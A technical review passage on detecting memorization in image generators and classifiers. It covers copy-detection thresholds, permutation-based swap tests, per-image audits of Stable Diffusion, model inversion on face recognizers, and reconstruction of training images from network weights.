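A fixed threshold treats a blue sky and an intricate lipstick alike. A common alternative compares the nearest training image with the runner-up. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, count a generated image $\hat{x}$ as memorized if

$$\lVert \hat{x}-x^{(1)}\rVert^2 \le c\,\lVert \hat{x}-x^{(2)}\rVert^2$$

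where $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the nearest and second-nearest training images and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take $c = 1/9$, which requires the nearest image to be at most a third as far away as the second. If the distances are 0.05 and 0.20, the left side is 0.0025 and the right side is 0.0044, so the rule reports a copy. For a blue sky with distances of 0.05 and 0.052, the right side is only 0.0003, and the rule correctly reports nothing.

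Suppose a shop uploaded the lipstick photograph twice and the second upload is at a distance of 0.051. The right side drops to 0.0003 again, and the rule fails to flag a picture that copies both. This is a serious defect, because generators are most likely to copy photographs that appear many times in the training set.

Nasr and colleagues used a more robust rule on CIFAR-10. They divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. A score below 1 means that the nearest image is less than half as far away as the 50 are on average. If the lipstick's other neighbors are all at 0.20, its score is 0.51 without the duplicate and 0.52 with it. The rule would still fail with fifty copies, because all 50 neighbors would be equally close and the score would be 2. Merging duplicates before searching is safest, but it requires a good copy detector. *MONET*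 used SSCD for this and removed 5.22 million images that a simpler method had missed.

### What searches of image generators found

Researchers have searched for near-copies far more often in the output of image generators than in feature visualizations. The results matter here because generators often serve as priors for optimized images. Somepalli and colleagues trained small diffusion models on photographs of celebrities. A model trained on 300 photographs mostly produced copies, and one trained on 3,000 produced them occasionally. For a model trained on the full set of 30,000, the generated images were about as similar to their nearest training photographs as the training photographs were to each other's nearest neighbors, with the two ranges of similarity largely overlapping. The researchers also found no significant copying in a larger model trained on ImageNet, from which they generated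 1,000 images for each of 100 classes.

Stable Diffusion copied from some of its training images. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from 9,000 training images and searched 12 million training images for matches to the outputs. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 percent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image, and many of these reproduced an object or background. The true rate was probably higher, because the search covered less than 0.6 percent of the training data. None of the outputs matched the image its caption came from, so comparing each output only with that image would have found no matches.

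Nasr and colleagues searched for whole-image copies. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated those images as likely copies and compared them with the training set. They confirmed 94 copied images by pixel distance, and 109 when they included near-copies identified by eye. The same method found 23 copies from 1,000 prompts on Google's Imagen. They also recovered 1,280 training images among about a million outputs from CIFAR-10 models.

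Duplication was a major factor in copying. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although their choice of prompts favored such images. Somepalli and colleagues found that when a generated image very closely matched a training image, the training image appeared 34.1 times in the training set on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image. But copying doesn't require duplication. Nasr and colleagues tried 500 unusual images from Imagen's training set, and Imagen reproduced three that were unique in the set. Small training sets also produce copying without duplicates.

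In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extended these findings by extracting training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that copying persisted even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. For generators that take no prompt, the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a method that steers them with a classifier trained on their own outputs. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the earlier searches all relied on outside help, such as captions, the training set or several trained models. A count of recovered images is therefore a lower bound on what a generator has memorized.

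### Why a standard test can accuse the innocent

All of these counts depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and a threshold alone doesn't show how often innocent images would cross it. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed a statistical test instead. It uses the training images $T$, a set of held-out images, and a set of generated images. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its nearest training image. For a random generated image $Y$ and a random held-out image $X$, define

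$$\Delta_T = \Pr[\,d(Y) > d(X)\,]$$

If the generator has learned the true distribution, its images should be no closer to the training set than fresh photographs are, and $\Delta_T$ should be one half. To estimate it, compare every one of the $m$ generated images with every one of the $n$ held-out images, and let $U$ be the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set. The test converts this into a standard score:

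$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

Meehan and colleagues took a value far below zero as a sign of copying and a value far above zero as a sign of a poor fit. A model may copy in one region and fit badly in another, so they also divided the images into clusters and averaged the scores across them. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) argues that a model could still copy in regions the clustering doesn't isolate.

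*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) demonstrates a more basic problem, using points instead of images. Majhi and Bagchi drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional bell curve. Their "model" drew 500 points from a bell curve with the same center and 0.7 times the spread. Its points were on average 1.77 from the nearest training point, compared with 2.14 for the held-out points. $Z_U$ was −9.8, which means that a generated point was farther from its nearest training point than a held-out point was in only about 26 percent of pairs. The model could not have copied the training points because it never saw them, yet this result would usually be read as overwhelming evidence of copying.

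The model's points were close to the training points because they stayed near the center, where data of this kind are densest. They were equally close to the held-out points. A generator that produces only the most ordinary lipsticks would get the same result, and a set of optimized explanations that represent their classes well might too. The arithmetic of the test is sound, but a value of $\Delta_T$ below one half doesn't imply that the model had access to the training set.

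### The swap test

Majhi and Bagchi's solution is to test whether the generated images resemble the training images more than they resemble held-out images of the same kind. Suppose someone randomly divides a pool of photographs into two equal sets, $T$ and $H$, and trains the model only on $T$. If the model's outputs don't depend on which photographs landed in $T$, then randomly swapping the labels "training" and "held-out" should make no systematic difference to any measure of resemblance.

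The test begins with a score $S$ that is higher when the outputs resemble $T$ more than $H$. The auditor computes it for the true labels, then shuffles the labels $B$ times and computes it again each time, leaving the outputs and photographs unchanged. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles that score at least } S\}}{1 + B}$$

If the labels are arbitrary, the true labeling is one more random labeling, so its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the $B+1$ scores. With $B = 199$, the chance that the true score is among the top ten is at most 10 in 200, or 5 percent, and ties can only lower it. This guarantee holds for any score and any number of images. If no shuffle reaches the true score, $p = 1/200 = 0.005$, the smallest value possible. If nine do, $p = 10/200 = 0.05$. If 25 do, $p = 26/200 = 0.13$, the value Majhi and Bagchi obtained for one diffusion model trained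 on 1,000 images.

In the bell-curve example, the swap test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the narrow model and 0.0005 for a different model that copied a fifth of its points from the training set.

A low p-value shows that the outputs depend on which photographs were used in training, but this can happen without copying. An overfitted model may produce images slightly nearer to its training set on average without reproducing any of it. The meaning of a rejection therefore depends on the score. One option is the nearest-neighbor fraction, the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. Another is a near-duplicate count, the number of outputs within a small distance $r_0$ of a training image minus the number within $r_0$ of a held-out image. Majhi and Bagchi set $r_0$ to a quarter of the typical distance between neighboring real images.

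They compared these scores on 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10, whose outputs they could all check against the training set. Four generators copied heavily, with at least a fifth of their outputs within $r_0$ of a training image. Another 24 copied almost nothing, with at most six copies among 500 outputs. They set aside the one borderline case. The table shows the results at the 5 percent level. The held-out images were chosen at random, except for three generators that had trained on every available image and needed a separate test set.

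| Score | Compared with | Copiers detected (of 4) | Non-copiers flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copying statistic $Z_U$ | Normal curve | 4 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbor fraction | Shuffled labels | 4 | 7 |
| Data-copying statistic $Z_U$ | Shuffled labels | 4 | 5 |
| Count of near-duplicates | Shuffled labels | 4 | 0 |

Shuffling the labels halved the number of non-copiers that $Z_U$ flagged. Most of the models it still flagged were probably overfitting. The count doesn't flag these models because only near-copies can raise it. The count is also more sensitive to a few copies. When Majhi and Bagchi planted ten copies among 500 outputs of a model that copied nothing, the count detected them in every trial, whereas the nearest-neighbor fraction needed about 50 copies.

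Majhi and Bagchi recommend a score that is related to the count but uses topology to combine all distances up to $r_0$. It flagged one of the 24 non-copiers, about what chance would produce, and its decisions depend somewhat less on the choice of $r_0$. It can also be used to estimate how many distinct training images a model has copied. For a generator that made 401 copies of 128 images, the estimate was 116. The comparison of the 29 generators used small models and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Majhi and Bagchi also ran the swap test on Stable Diffusion, with its outputs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels or fewer. Their recommended score gave low p-values for prompts known to trigger memorized images, but not for ordinary captions. They had no random split, so they replaced the held-out photographs with training photographs that the model had not memorized, and had to assume that these were otherwise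 like the memorized ones. $Z_U$ gave low p-values even for the ordinary captions, which suggests that the two groups did differ.

### Auditing one image at a time

The swap test covers a whole set of outputs. An auditor may instead want to know whether a generator has memorized one particular photograph, in which case there is nothing to shuffle. Majhi and Bagchi's answer is to compare the photograph with control photographs that the generator has not memorized, after treating them all the same way. If $s$ is the candidate's similarity to the images generated from its prompts, and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the corresponding similarities for $N$ controls, then

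$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_j \ge s\}}{N+1}$$

A test of this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used *MemBench* (2024), a collection of prompts known to trigger memorized images. It covered the 61 original images that could still be retrieved. Each image's score was the median SSCD similarity between it and everything generated from its prompts. The controls were 300 captions of other training images, with 12 generations each.

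Testing 61 images at the 5 percent level would produce about three false positives even if none were memorized. To limit these false positives, Majhi and Bagchi used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is no greater than $0.05k/61$. It selects every image up to that rank, so that on average at most 5 percent of the selected images are false positives. The audit certified 36 of the 61 images. As a check, they treated 61 of the controls as candidates in each of 20,000 random splits, and the audit certified any of them in only 0.01 percent of the splits.

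Two obvious ways of choosing the comparison gave wrong answers. One is to check whether images generated from a caption resemble the caption's own photograph more than random photographs. They nearly always should, because the caption describes the photograph. Images generated from a caption about a red lipstick show red lipsticks, which look more like the original lipstick than like a bus. This design produced 596 false discoveries among 2,365 controls. The correct comparison is with how closely images generated from other captions resemble those captions' own photographs.

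The other mistake is to build the null by drawing at random from a pool of single generations from many captions. Some captions consistently produce closer likenesses than others, and mixing them averages this variation away. The medians of random draws from the pool had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for the medians of real control captions. Because the null was about a third as wide as it should have been, ordinary likenesses appeared extraordinary and the audit made 47 discoveries. Generating more images from the same captions doesn't solve the problem, because the null would still lack variation between captions.

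The number of controls also limits the result. With 61 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/62, or 0.016, so the procedure can't certify any images unless at least 20 reach that value. It certified 32 images with these controls, and increasing the number of control captions to 300 lowered the minimum p-value to 0.003 and added the other four.

### Occasional copies and copied templates

A median measures typical copying, so it barely changes if a prompt reproduces a photograph in one of every fifteen attempts. *MemBench*'s rule counts an image as memorized if any generation exceeds an SSCD similarity of 0.5, and it flagged 39 of the 61. Nine of these were missing from the audit's 36. Majhi and Bagchi replaced each image's median similarity with its highest, and compared that with the highest similarities of the controls. With 12 generations per image, this certified about 46 images,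 compared with about 35 for the median. Most of the nine disputed images really were copied occasionally, so the main fault of the fixed rule was that it had no error rate.

The distinction matters when a developer claims to have stopped a model from copying. With one method that adjusts the prompt before generation, the median audit certified none of the 61 images, but 21 still had at least one generation above 0.5. The model no longer copied the images routinely, but it probably still copied some of them occasionally.

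Sometimes a generator copies something that many photographs share. Webster uses the term "template verbatims" for cases where most of a training image reappears intact while some part varies. Majhi and Bagchi found a clear example in Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data included 65 product pictures of one room with different floorings. They assembled 164 candidate images and tested whether each prompt reproduced the image with the matching caption. The audit certified none of the prompts, although 1,184 of 1,576 generations closely matched at least one candidate. When a match with any candidate counted, the audit selected 189 of 197 prompts. They treat this number as descriptive because the control captions covered general subjects, while most of the candidates showed floors.

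A modified model can also reproduce training images that the original model memorized. RealisticVision 5.1 is a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was made by training version 1.4 further. The audit certified 30 images as copies for RealisticVision, and 29 of them were among the 36 certified for version 1.4. Anyone who uses a modified generator as a prior should therefore also search the original model's training data.

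### Pictures assembled from patches

A picture can consist almost entirely of training material without resembling any one training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how diffusion models might produce such pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. Suppose it did this perfectly for its training set. At each step it would estimate, for every training image $\varphi$, the probability that the current noisy picture $x$ began as that image:

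$$W(\varphi \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\varphi\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The model then moves $x$ toward the training images in proportion to these probabilities. Moving closer to one image raises its probability, which strengthens the pull toward it, until the picture becomes an exact copy. A perfect model of this kind can only reproduce its training set.

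Many real models use convolutional networks, which compute the change to each pixel from only the patch around it. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible model under this restriction. It applies the same formula to each patch separately, so the upper left of the picture may follow one training photograph while the lower right follows another. The picture becomes a mosaic of training patches that fit together where they overlap. This theory has almost no adjustable parameters, yet it predicted individual outputs of trained convolutional models with a median $r^2$ (the share of pixel variation explained) of about 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets. For models that also use attention, which connects distant parts of an image, the median on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77.

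In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) doubt that the patch theory is the whole explanation. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, with three layers that shrink the image, produced new faces. A version with four such layers, which lets each pixel depend on a wider area, mostly produced copies, as the patch theory would suggest. But using fewer channels or treating the image borders differently also changed the results markedly, even though neither changed the size of the area each pixel depends on. The patch theory is therefore strong evidence about one kind of generator but weaker evidence about generators in general.

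Mosaics of training images are hard to detect by searching the training set. An image that combines a lipstick tip from one photograph with a tube from another could go undetected by every whole-image test. Searching patch by patch could find the copied pieces, but small patches very often match by chance, since one piece of white background looks much like another. The swap test could provide a null distribution for these matches if it shuffled whole photographs, keeping each one's patches together. A picture made of patches from $T$ should then score higher than one made of edges and textures that are equally common in $H$.

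### Auditing a handful of optimized explanations

The swap test can handle even a small set of extreme outputs, such as ten images optimized for ten units, because it treats the outputs as fixed and shuffles only the real photographs. But the researcher must split the photographs at random before training and treat both halves alike in the rest of the procedure. A generator used as a prior could cause a rejection by itself if it was trained on $T$ and not on $H$, as could reference images taken from $T$ or a researcher who looked through $T$ before choosing which pictures to keep.

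The small number of pictures is a greater obstacle. Suppose that $j$ of them are near-copies of $j$ different training photographs, and none is close to a held-out one. A shuffle matches the true count only if all $j$ photographs keep the label "training". If the training and held-out sets are the same size, the probability of this is about $2^{-j}$. One copy therefore gives a p-value of about 0.5, even if it is perfect. Four copies give about 0.06, and at least five are needed to get below 0.05. A larger held-out set lowers the p-value. With 19 held-out photographs for every training photograph, a single copied photograph would keep its label in about one shuffle out of 20, giving a p-value of about 0.05.

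The test's result also depends on how the researcher splits the data. If the researcher randomly divides forty studio shots of one lipstick between the two sets, an optimized image that resembles all of them will be close to both sets, and the test will show nothing unusual. Keeping all the shots of each product in the same set would reveal that the unit had learned that lipstick.

For a single picture, the alternative is to compare it with controls made by the same kind of search, with the same prior, number of steps and random starts, on networks that were not trained on the photographs in question. Researchers can make mistakes here similar to Majhi and Bagchi's two. A picture made for a lipstick unit will resemble lipstick photographs more than random ones, so the comparison has to be with other lipsticks. And a hundred runs on one control network can't replace many control networks,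 because the runs all share that network's peculiarities. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 control networks. If the researcher keeps the clearest of 50 pictures, each control must also be the clearest of 50.

Repetition is weaker evidence of copying in optimized images than in generator outputs. Nasr and colleagues could treat ten nearly identical outputs as a sign of copying because a generator normally gives a different image each time. Activation maximization often produces similar images from different starting points simply because the unit has a strong peak there. Repetition is an imperfect sign even for generators. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes "spurious" samples, which closely resemble other outputs but no training image. They are most common when the training set is slightly too large for the model to memorize.

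Finally, the distance measure needs testing on optimized images. SSCD learned to recognize edited photographs, and it may not recognize a photograph that optimization has turned into repeated fragments with odd colors. The audit can test this with planted copies that have the distortions optimization typically produces. If it misses most of them, finding no copies among the real optimized images is very weak evidence that there are none.

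## Recovering training images from a classifier

A similarity search can show that an optimized image copies nothing, but the network may still contain training images that this kind of optimization does not favor. Which images can be recovered from a classifier depends heavily on the objective. Model inversion searches for an input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, while weight-based reconstruction searches for a set of inputs that together account for the values of the weights.

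### Maximizing the score for a class

Model inversion is activation maximization with a class output as the unit. The person running it, the attacker, wants to learn about private training data rather than to interpret the network. Attackers now usually start with a generator $G$ trained on public images of the same general kind, such as faces, and search over its codes $w$:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big(-\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big)$$

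Here $P_T(y \mid G(w))$ is the probability that the target classifier $T$ assigns to the chosen class $y$, and $L_{\text{prior}}$ penalizes unrealistic images. This is essentially the same generator-prior search that produced the 2016 feature visualizations.

A linear classifier illustrates why the result tends to be a class representative. Suppose the score for "lipstick" is $\theta \cdot x$, a weighted sum of pixel values. Among images of a fixed length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), the one with the highest score is a multiple of $\theta$. If training starts from zero, $\theta$ is a blend of training images, because each step adds some multiple of every lipstick photograph and subtracts some multiple of every other photograph. The search then returns a blend of the whole training set. A deep network isn't linear, and its score may happen to peak at a real photograph,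 but the objective doesn't favor real photographs. An image with the most typical tip, tube and angle can score higher than any photograph in the class.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues point out in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) that model inversion produces images resembling the training data only when the members of a class look alike. On the varied classes of CIFAR-10, simple model inversion gives pictures that people can't recognize. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and others applied the method to a face-recognition model in which each class was one person. The photographs in such a class have little in common except that person's face, so the image produced for each class is a portrait.

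The portrait can breach the person's privacy, since an attacker who knows only a name may learn what the person looks like. But it doesn't show that the classifier stores any particular photograph. The pose, lighting and expression may match none of the person's photographs. How the developers divided the data into classes largely determines whether the search is harmless or invasive.

### How often the reconstructed faces are right

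To score an attack, researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs. They count a reconstruction as a success if this classifier also assigns it to the intended person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these successes are adversarial artifacts, which both classifiers assign to the intended person even though they don't look like that person.

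In one test, Ho and colleagues ran an attack called PPA on a network trained to recognize the 530 people in FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. They kept only the reconstructions that did not show the intended person, and the second classifier still accepted 89.04 percent of them. It accepted 0.94 percent of an equal number of unrelated natural faces, each given a random FaceScrub name. With a different second classifier, the figures were 73.95 and 0.22 percent. With a different attack on another collection, CelebA, they were 97.55 percent and zero.

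Ho and colleagues connect these failures to Type I adversarial examples. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, the network's answer changes although a person sees no difference. In a Type I example, a person sees something different but the network's answer stays the same:

$$T(x') = T(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{oracle}}(x') \neq f_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

where $x$ is a real photograph of the person, $x'$ is the reconstruction and $f_{\text{oracle}}$ is an ideal judge of what an image shows. A failed reconstruction that the target classifier accepts meets this definition exactly, but only because the two definitions are the same. The definition doesn't explain why a second classifier, which played no part in the search, makes the same mistake. The stronger evidence is the transfer from one classifier to the other, since adversarial inputs made for one network often fool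 others trained on similar data for the same task.

The search selected reconstructions that scored high on the target classifier, whereas the natural faces were a random sample. A better control would be natural faces that the target classifier misidentifies as the intended person. If the second classifier also identified most of those as that person, part of the 89 percent could be due to partial likeness, such as matching hair and jaw.

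Ho and colleagues also re-examined 27 setups from earlier research, using Gemini 2.0, a multimodal model that takes both images and text, to judge the reconstructions. They showed Gemini each reconstruction next to four real photographs and asked whether they all showed the same person. The table gives four of the setups. Its last two columns show how often the second classifier accepted the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and how often it accepted those that Gemini rejected.

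| Attack and private data | Images used to train the generator | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | Second classifier's acceptance when Gemini accepted | Second classifier's acceptance when Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Photographs of faces | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
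| PLG-MI, CelebA | CelebA photographs of other people | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| KEDMI, CelebA | Photographs of faces | 42.5% | 38.1% | 44.3% | 41.3% |

In three of the four rows, the second classifier accepted good and bad reconstructions at almost the same rate. The two success rates for KEDMI are close, but the second classifier was hardly better than chance at identifying which reconstructions had succeeded. In the 23 setups without special defenses, no attack reached 80 percent success by Gemini's judgment. The other four setups tested training methods meant to reduce leakage, and in these the second classifier accepted between 15 and 41 percent of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. The choice of judge also affected which defense looked better. Attackers succeeded less often against transfer learning than against the removal of some connections between layers by the standard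 score (34 versus 43 percent), but more often by Gemini's (25 versus 19 percent).

Gemini also makes mistakes, and it did worse on reconstructions than on real photographs. On pairs of real FaceScrub photographs, it accepted 93.84 percent of the matching pairs and 4.41 percent of the mismatched ones. For reconstructions, four people labeled each of 300 images, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 22.88 percent of those that people rejected, and leaving out the disputed images probably made the test easier. In another comparison with human judgment, the false-positive rate was 15.13 percent for Gemini and 43.70 percent for the second classifier. Human judgment therefore confirms that the standard score is too high, but 43.70 percent is only about half the false-positive rate that Gemini's verdicts imply for many of the strongest attacks. The paper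 doesn't identify the judge behind the 89.04 percent. It was probably Gemini, since most related figures in the appendix match Gemini's verdicts.

The standard score can also be too low. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary second classifier and with one trained to resist adversarial examples. On FaceScrub, switching from the ordinary to the resistant classifier lowered the success rate from 82.3 to 46.3 percent for an ordinary target network, but raised it from 43.0 to 90.1 percent for a target network also trained to resist adversarial examples. The drop for the ordinary network fits the finding of Ho and colleagues, although on CelebA the success rate for an ordinary network rose slightly, from 45.9 to 51.8 percent. Smith and colleagues do not treat either classifier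 as ground truth. Their results suggest that the score partly measures how similar the second classifier's features are to the target's.

Even a perfect judge of faces would assess only whether a picture shows the right person, and so would count both a near-copy of a training photograph and a new likeness of that person as successes.

### Solving for the training set

Haim and colleagues asked whether someone could recover a classifier's training images from its weights alone. Their method relies on what happens to a network when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly.

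Take a classifier with two classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Its output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ depends on the weights $\theta$ and the image $x$, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. Let $q_i = y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i)$, which is positive when the network classifies example $i$ correctly and grows with its confidence. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-q_i}\big)$$

This sum never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the $q_i$. Haim and colleagues consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number. The weights of such a network can grow forever without changing any prediction, but their direction (their sizes relative to one another) converges.

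The least confident examples determine that direction. Example $i$ influences each training step in proportion to $1/(1+e^{q_i})$, which is about 0.12 when $q_i = 2$ and 0.00005 when $q_i = 10$. Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky make this precise for training with infinitely small steps. The direction of the weights converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_{\theta} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

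The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a $q_i$ of at least 1. This is equivalent to fixing the size of the weights and making the smallest $q_i$, called the margin, as large as possible. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be optimal.

To find those conditions, give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and form the Lagrangian

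$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\big(y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) - 1\big)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives the stationarity equation:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

The weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples. The conditions also require $\lambda_i = 0$ unless $q_i = 1$, so only the examples on the margin contribute.

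In a linear classifier, the gradient at $x_i$ is $x_i$, so the equation describes a single blend of images that can't be separated without more information. A network with hidden neurons provides much more information. With one hidden layer, each neuron's incoming weights are a blend of only the margin images that activate it, so a thousand neurons can provide a thousand different blends of the same images.

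The attacker knows the weights and wants the images, so the search adjusts $m$ candidate images $x_i$ and their multipliers $\lambda_i$ to minimize

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(-\lambda_i, 0) + \alpha_3 L_{\text{prior}}$$

The first term measures how far the candidates are from accounting for the weights. The second penalizes negative multipliers, and the third can express knowledge about the data, such as the range of possible pixel values. The attacker may not know how many training images there were, but using too many candidates does little harm. A surplus candidate can duplicate another, or it can have a multiplier of zero, in which case it doesn't affect the sum and can look like anything.

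Haim and colleagues trained one network to separate odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, and another to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and learned from 500 images. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, while its training images contain about 1.5 million pixel values, so the stationarity equation gives more scalar equations than unknown pixel values. Both networks classified all their training images correctly. On new images, the MNIST network was right 88.0 percent of the time and the CIFAR-10 network 77.6 percent.

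Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, each time starting from 1,000 candidates of random noise. The only prior was a penalty on pixel values outside the allowed range. Many candidates remained noise, but dozens became slightly noisy versions of individual training images. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts, and recovery became harder as the number of training images increased. Looking at the weights directly would have revealed much less, since the incoming weights of only three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons resembled a training image.

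To select the best reconstructions, Haim and colleagues used the real training set, which an attacker wouldn't have. They compared each training image with all 100,000 candidates, averaged the closest ones, and ranked the averages by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. With so many comparisons, some matches could arise by chance. The paper doesn't include the same comparison for held-out images, which would show how good a chance match can be. The best reconstructions are so detailed that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the paper treats an SSIM above 0.4 as good, and a count of recovered images that includes those near the cutoff would need the held-out comparison as a baseline.

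### Two searches on the same networks

Haim and colleagues also ran model inversion on these networks, generating 40,000 images for each. They maximized the network's output for half the images and minimized it for the other half, using many starting points and settings. Most of the images converged to a few similar, blurry pictures, which the researchers say are probably class averages. Weight-based reconstruction had recovered dozens of individual images from the same networks.

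In a smaller experiment, Haim and colleagues placed 20 training points on a circle, alternating between two classes, and trained a network to separate them. Model inversion found only the 7 points at local peaks or valleys of the network's output. The other 13 were on slopes, where the search could always improve the output by moving away from the training point. Weight-based reconstruction started with 100 random candidates and recovered all 20 points, apart from some noise, without any prior.

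The image comparison is somewhat unfavorable to model inversion, because "animals" and "odd digits" are very mixed classes and the search had no generator. With a generator and a class consisting of one person, model inversion would have produced a much better picture. But the picture would still have been a likeness of the class, since the objective wouldn't reward matching any one photograph.

*On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) compares activation maximization with weight-based reconstruction on networks designed to give the same output for an image and its mirror image. With 50 training images from CIFAR-10, the average dissimilarity between the training images and their reconstructions was 0.446 for activation maximization and 0.346 for weight-based reconstruction. On MNIST the two scores were much closer, at 0.482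 and 0.464. Both methods drifted toward symmetric pictures that average an image with its mirror image. So weight-based reconstruction can also produce averages, in this case because the network treats the two versions as the same input.

The objective therefore largely determines whether a search returns a class representative or a training example. If maximizing the lipstick score gives a generic lipstick, that is very weak evidence that the weights don't contain enough information to recover individual lipstick photographs, because the search would probably give a generic lipstick either way. Good performance on new images doesn't rule out stored examples either. The MNIST network classified 88 percent of new digits correctly, so it had learned something general about odd and even digits, but individual training images could still be recovered from its weights.

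These experiments show that such recovery is possible, but they don't show how common it is in the networks that people normally visualize. Haim and colleagues used fully connected networks and at most 1,000 training images, and found the search harder on convolutional networks. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes. With 500 training images each, a ten-class classifier yielded many more good reconstructions than a two-class one, perhaps because more of its training images were on a margin.

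The original method worked best when the first layer started with unusually small weights. Buzaglo and colleagues also got good results from ordinary starting weights by adding weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small during training. In their experiments, weight decay also moved more examples onto the margin. Their largest test used 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. Most of the images were on or near the margin, but only a few dozen had reconstructions with an SSIM above 0.4, so being on the margin is not enough to make an image recoverable in practice.

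### Other images that fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that their equations might have more than one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the equations can have infinitely many. The proof uses a property of networks with ReLU neurons, which output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. For all images that activate exactly the same neurons, the gradient is $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x) = Ax + c$, with the same matrix $A$ and vector $c$.

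Take a training image $x$ with multiplier $\lambda$. Replace it with two images, moved in opposite directions along some vector $\nu$:

$$z_1 = x + \alpha\nu \ \text{ with multiplier } \frac{\beta\lambda}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad z_2 = x - \beta\nu \ \text{ with multiplier } \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The image that moves less gets the larger multiplier. By the splitting lemma, the new set still satisfies the stationarity equation if both images activate the same neurons as $x$ and the network assigns them to the same class.

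Suppose an image has two pixels, with values $(0.4, 0.6)$, and a multiplier of 3. Raise the first pixel by 0.1 in one copy and lower it by 0.2 in the other. The new images are $(0.5, 0.6)$ with multiplier 2 and $(0.2, 0.6)$ with multiplier 1, and

$$2\,(0.5,\, 0.6) + 1\,(0.2,\, 0.6) = (1.2,\, 1.8) = 3\,(0.4,\, 0.6)$$

The multipliers still add up to 3, so the constant $c$ also contributes the same amount as before. The two new images therefore account for the weights exactly as well as the original did, although neither was in the training set.

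The example also works in reverse. If the real training images were $(0.5, 0.6)$ and $(0.2, 0.6)$, the single image $(0.4, 0.6)$ could replace both. So an exact solution can contain an average of training images, like the averages that model inversion returns.

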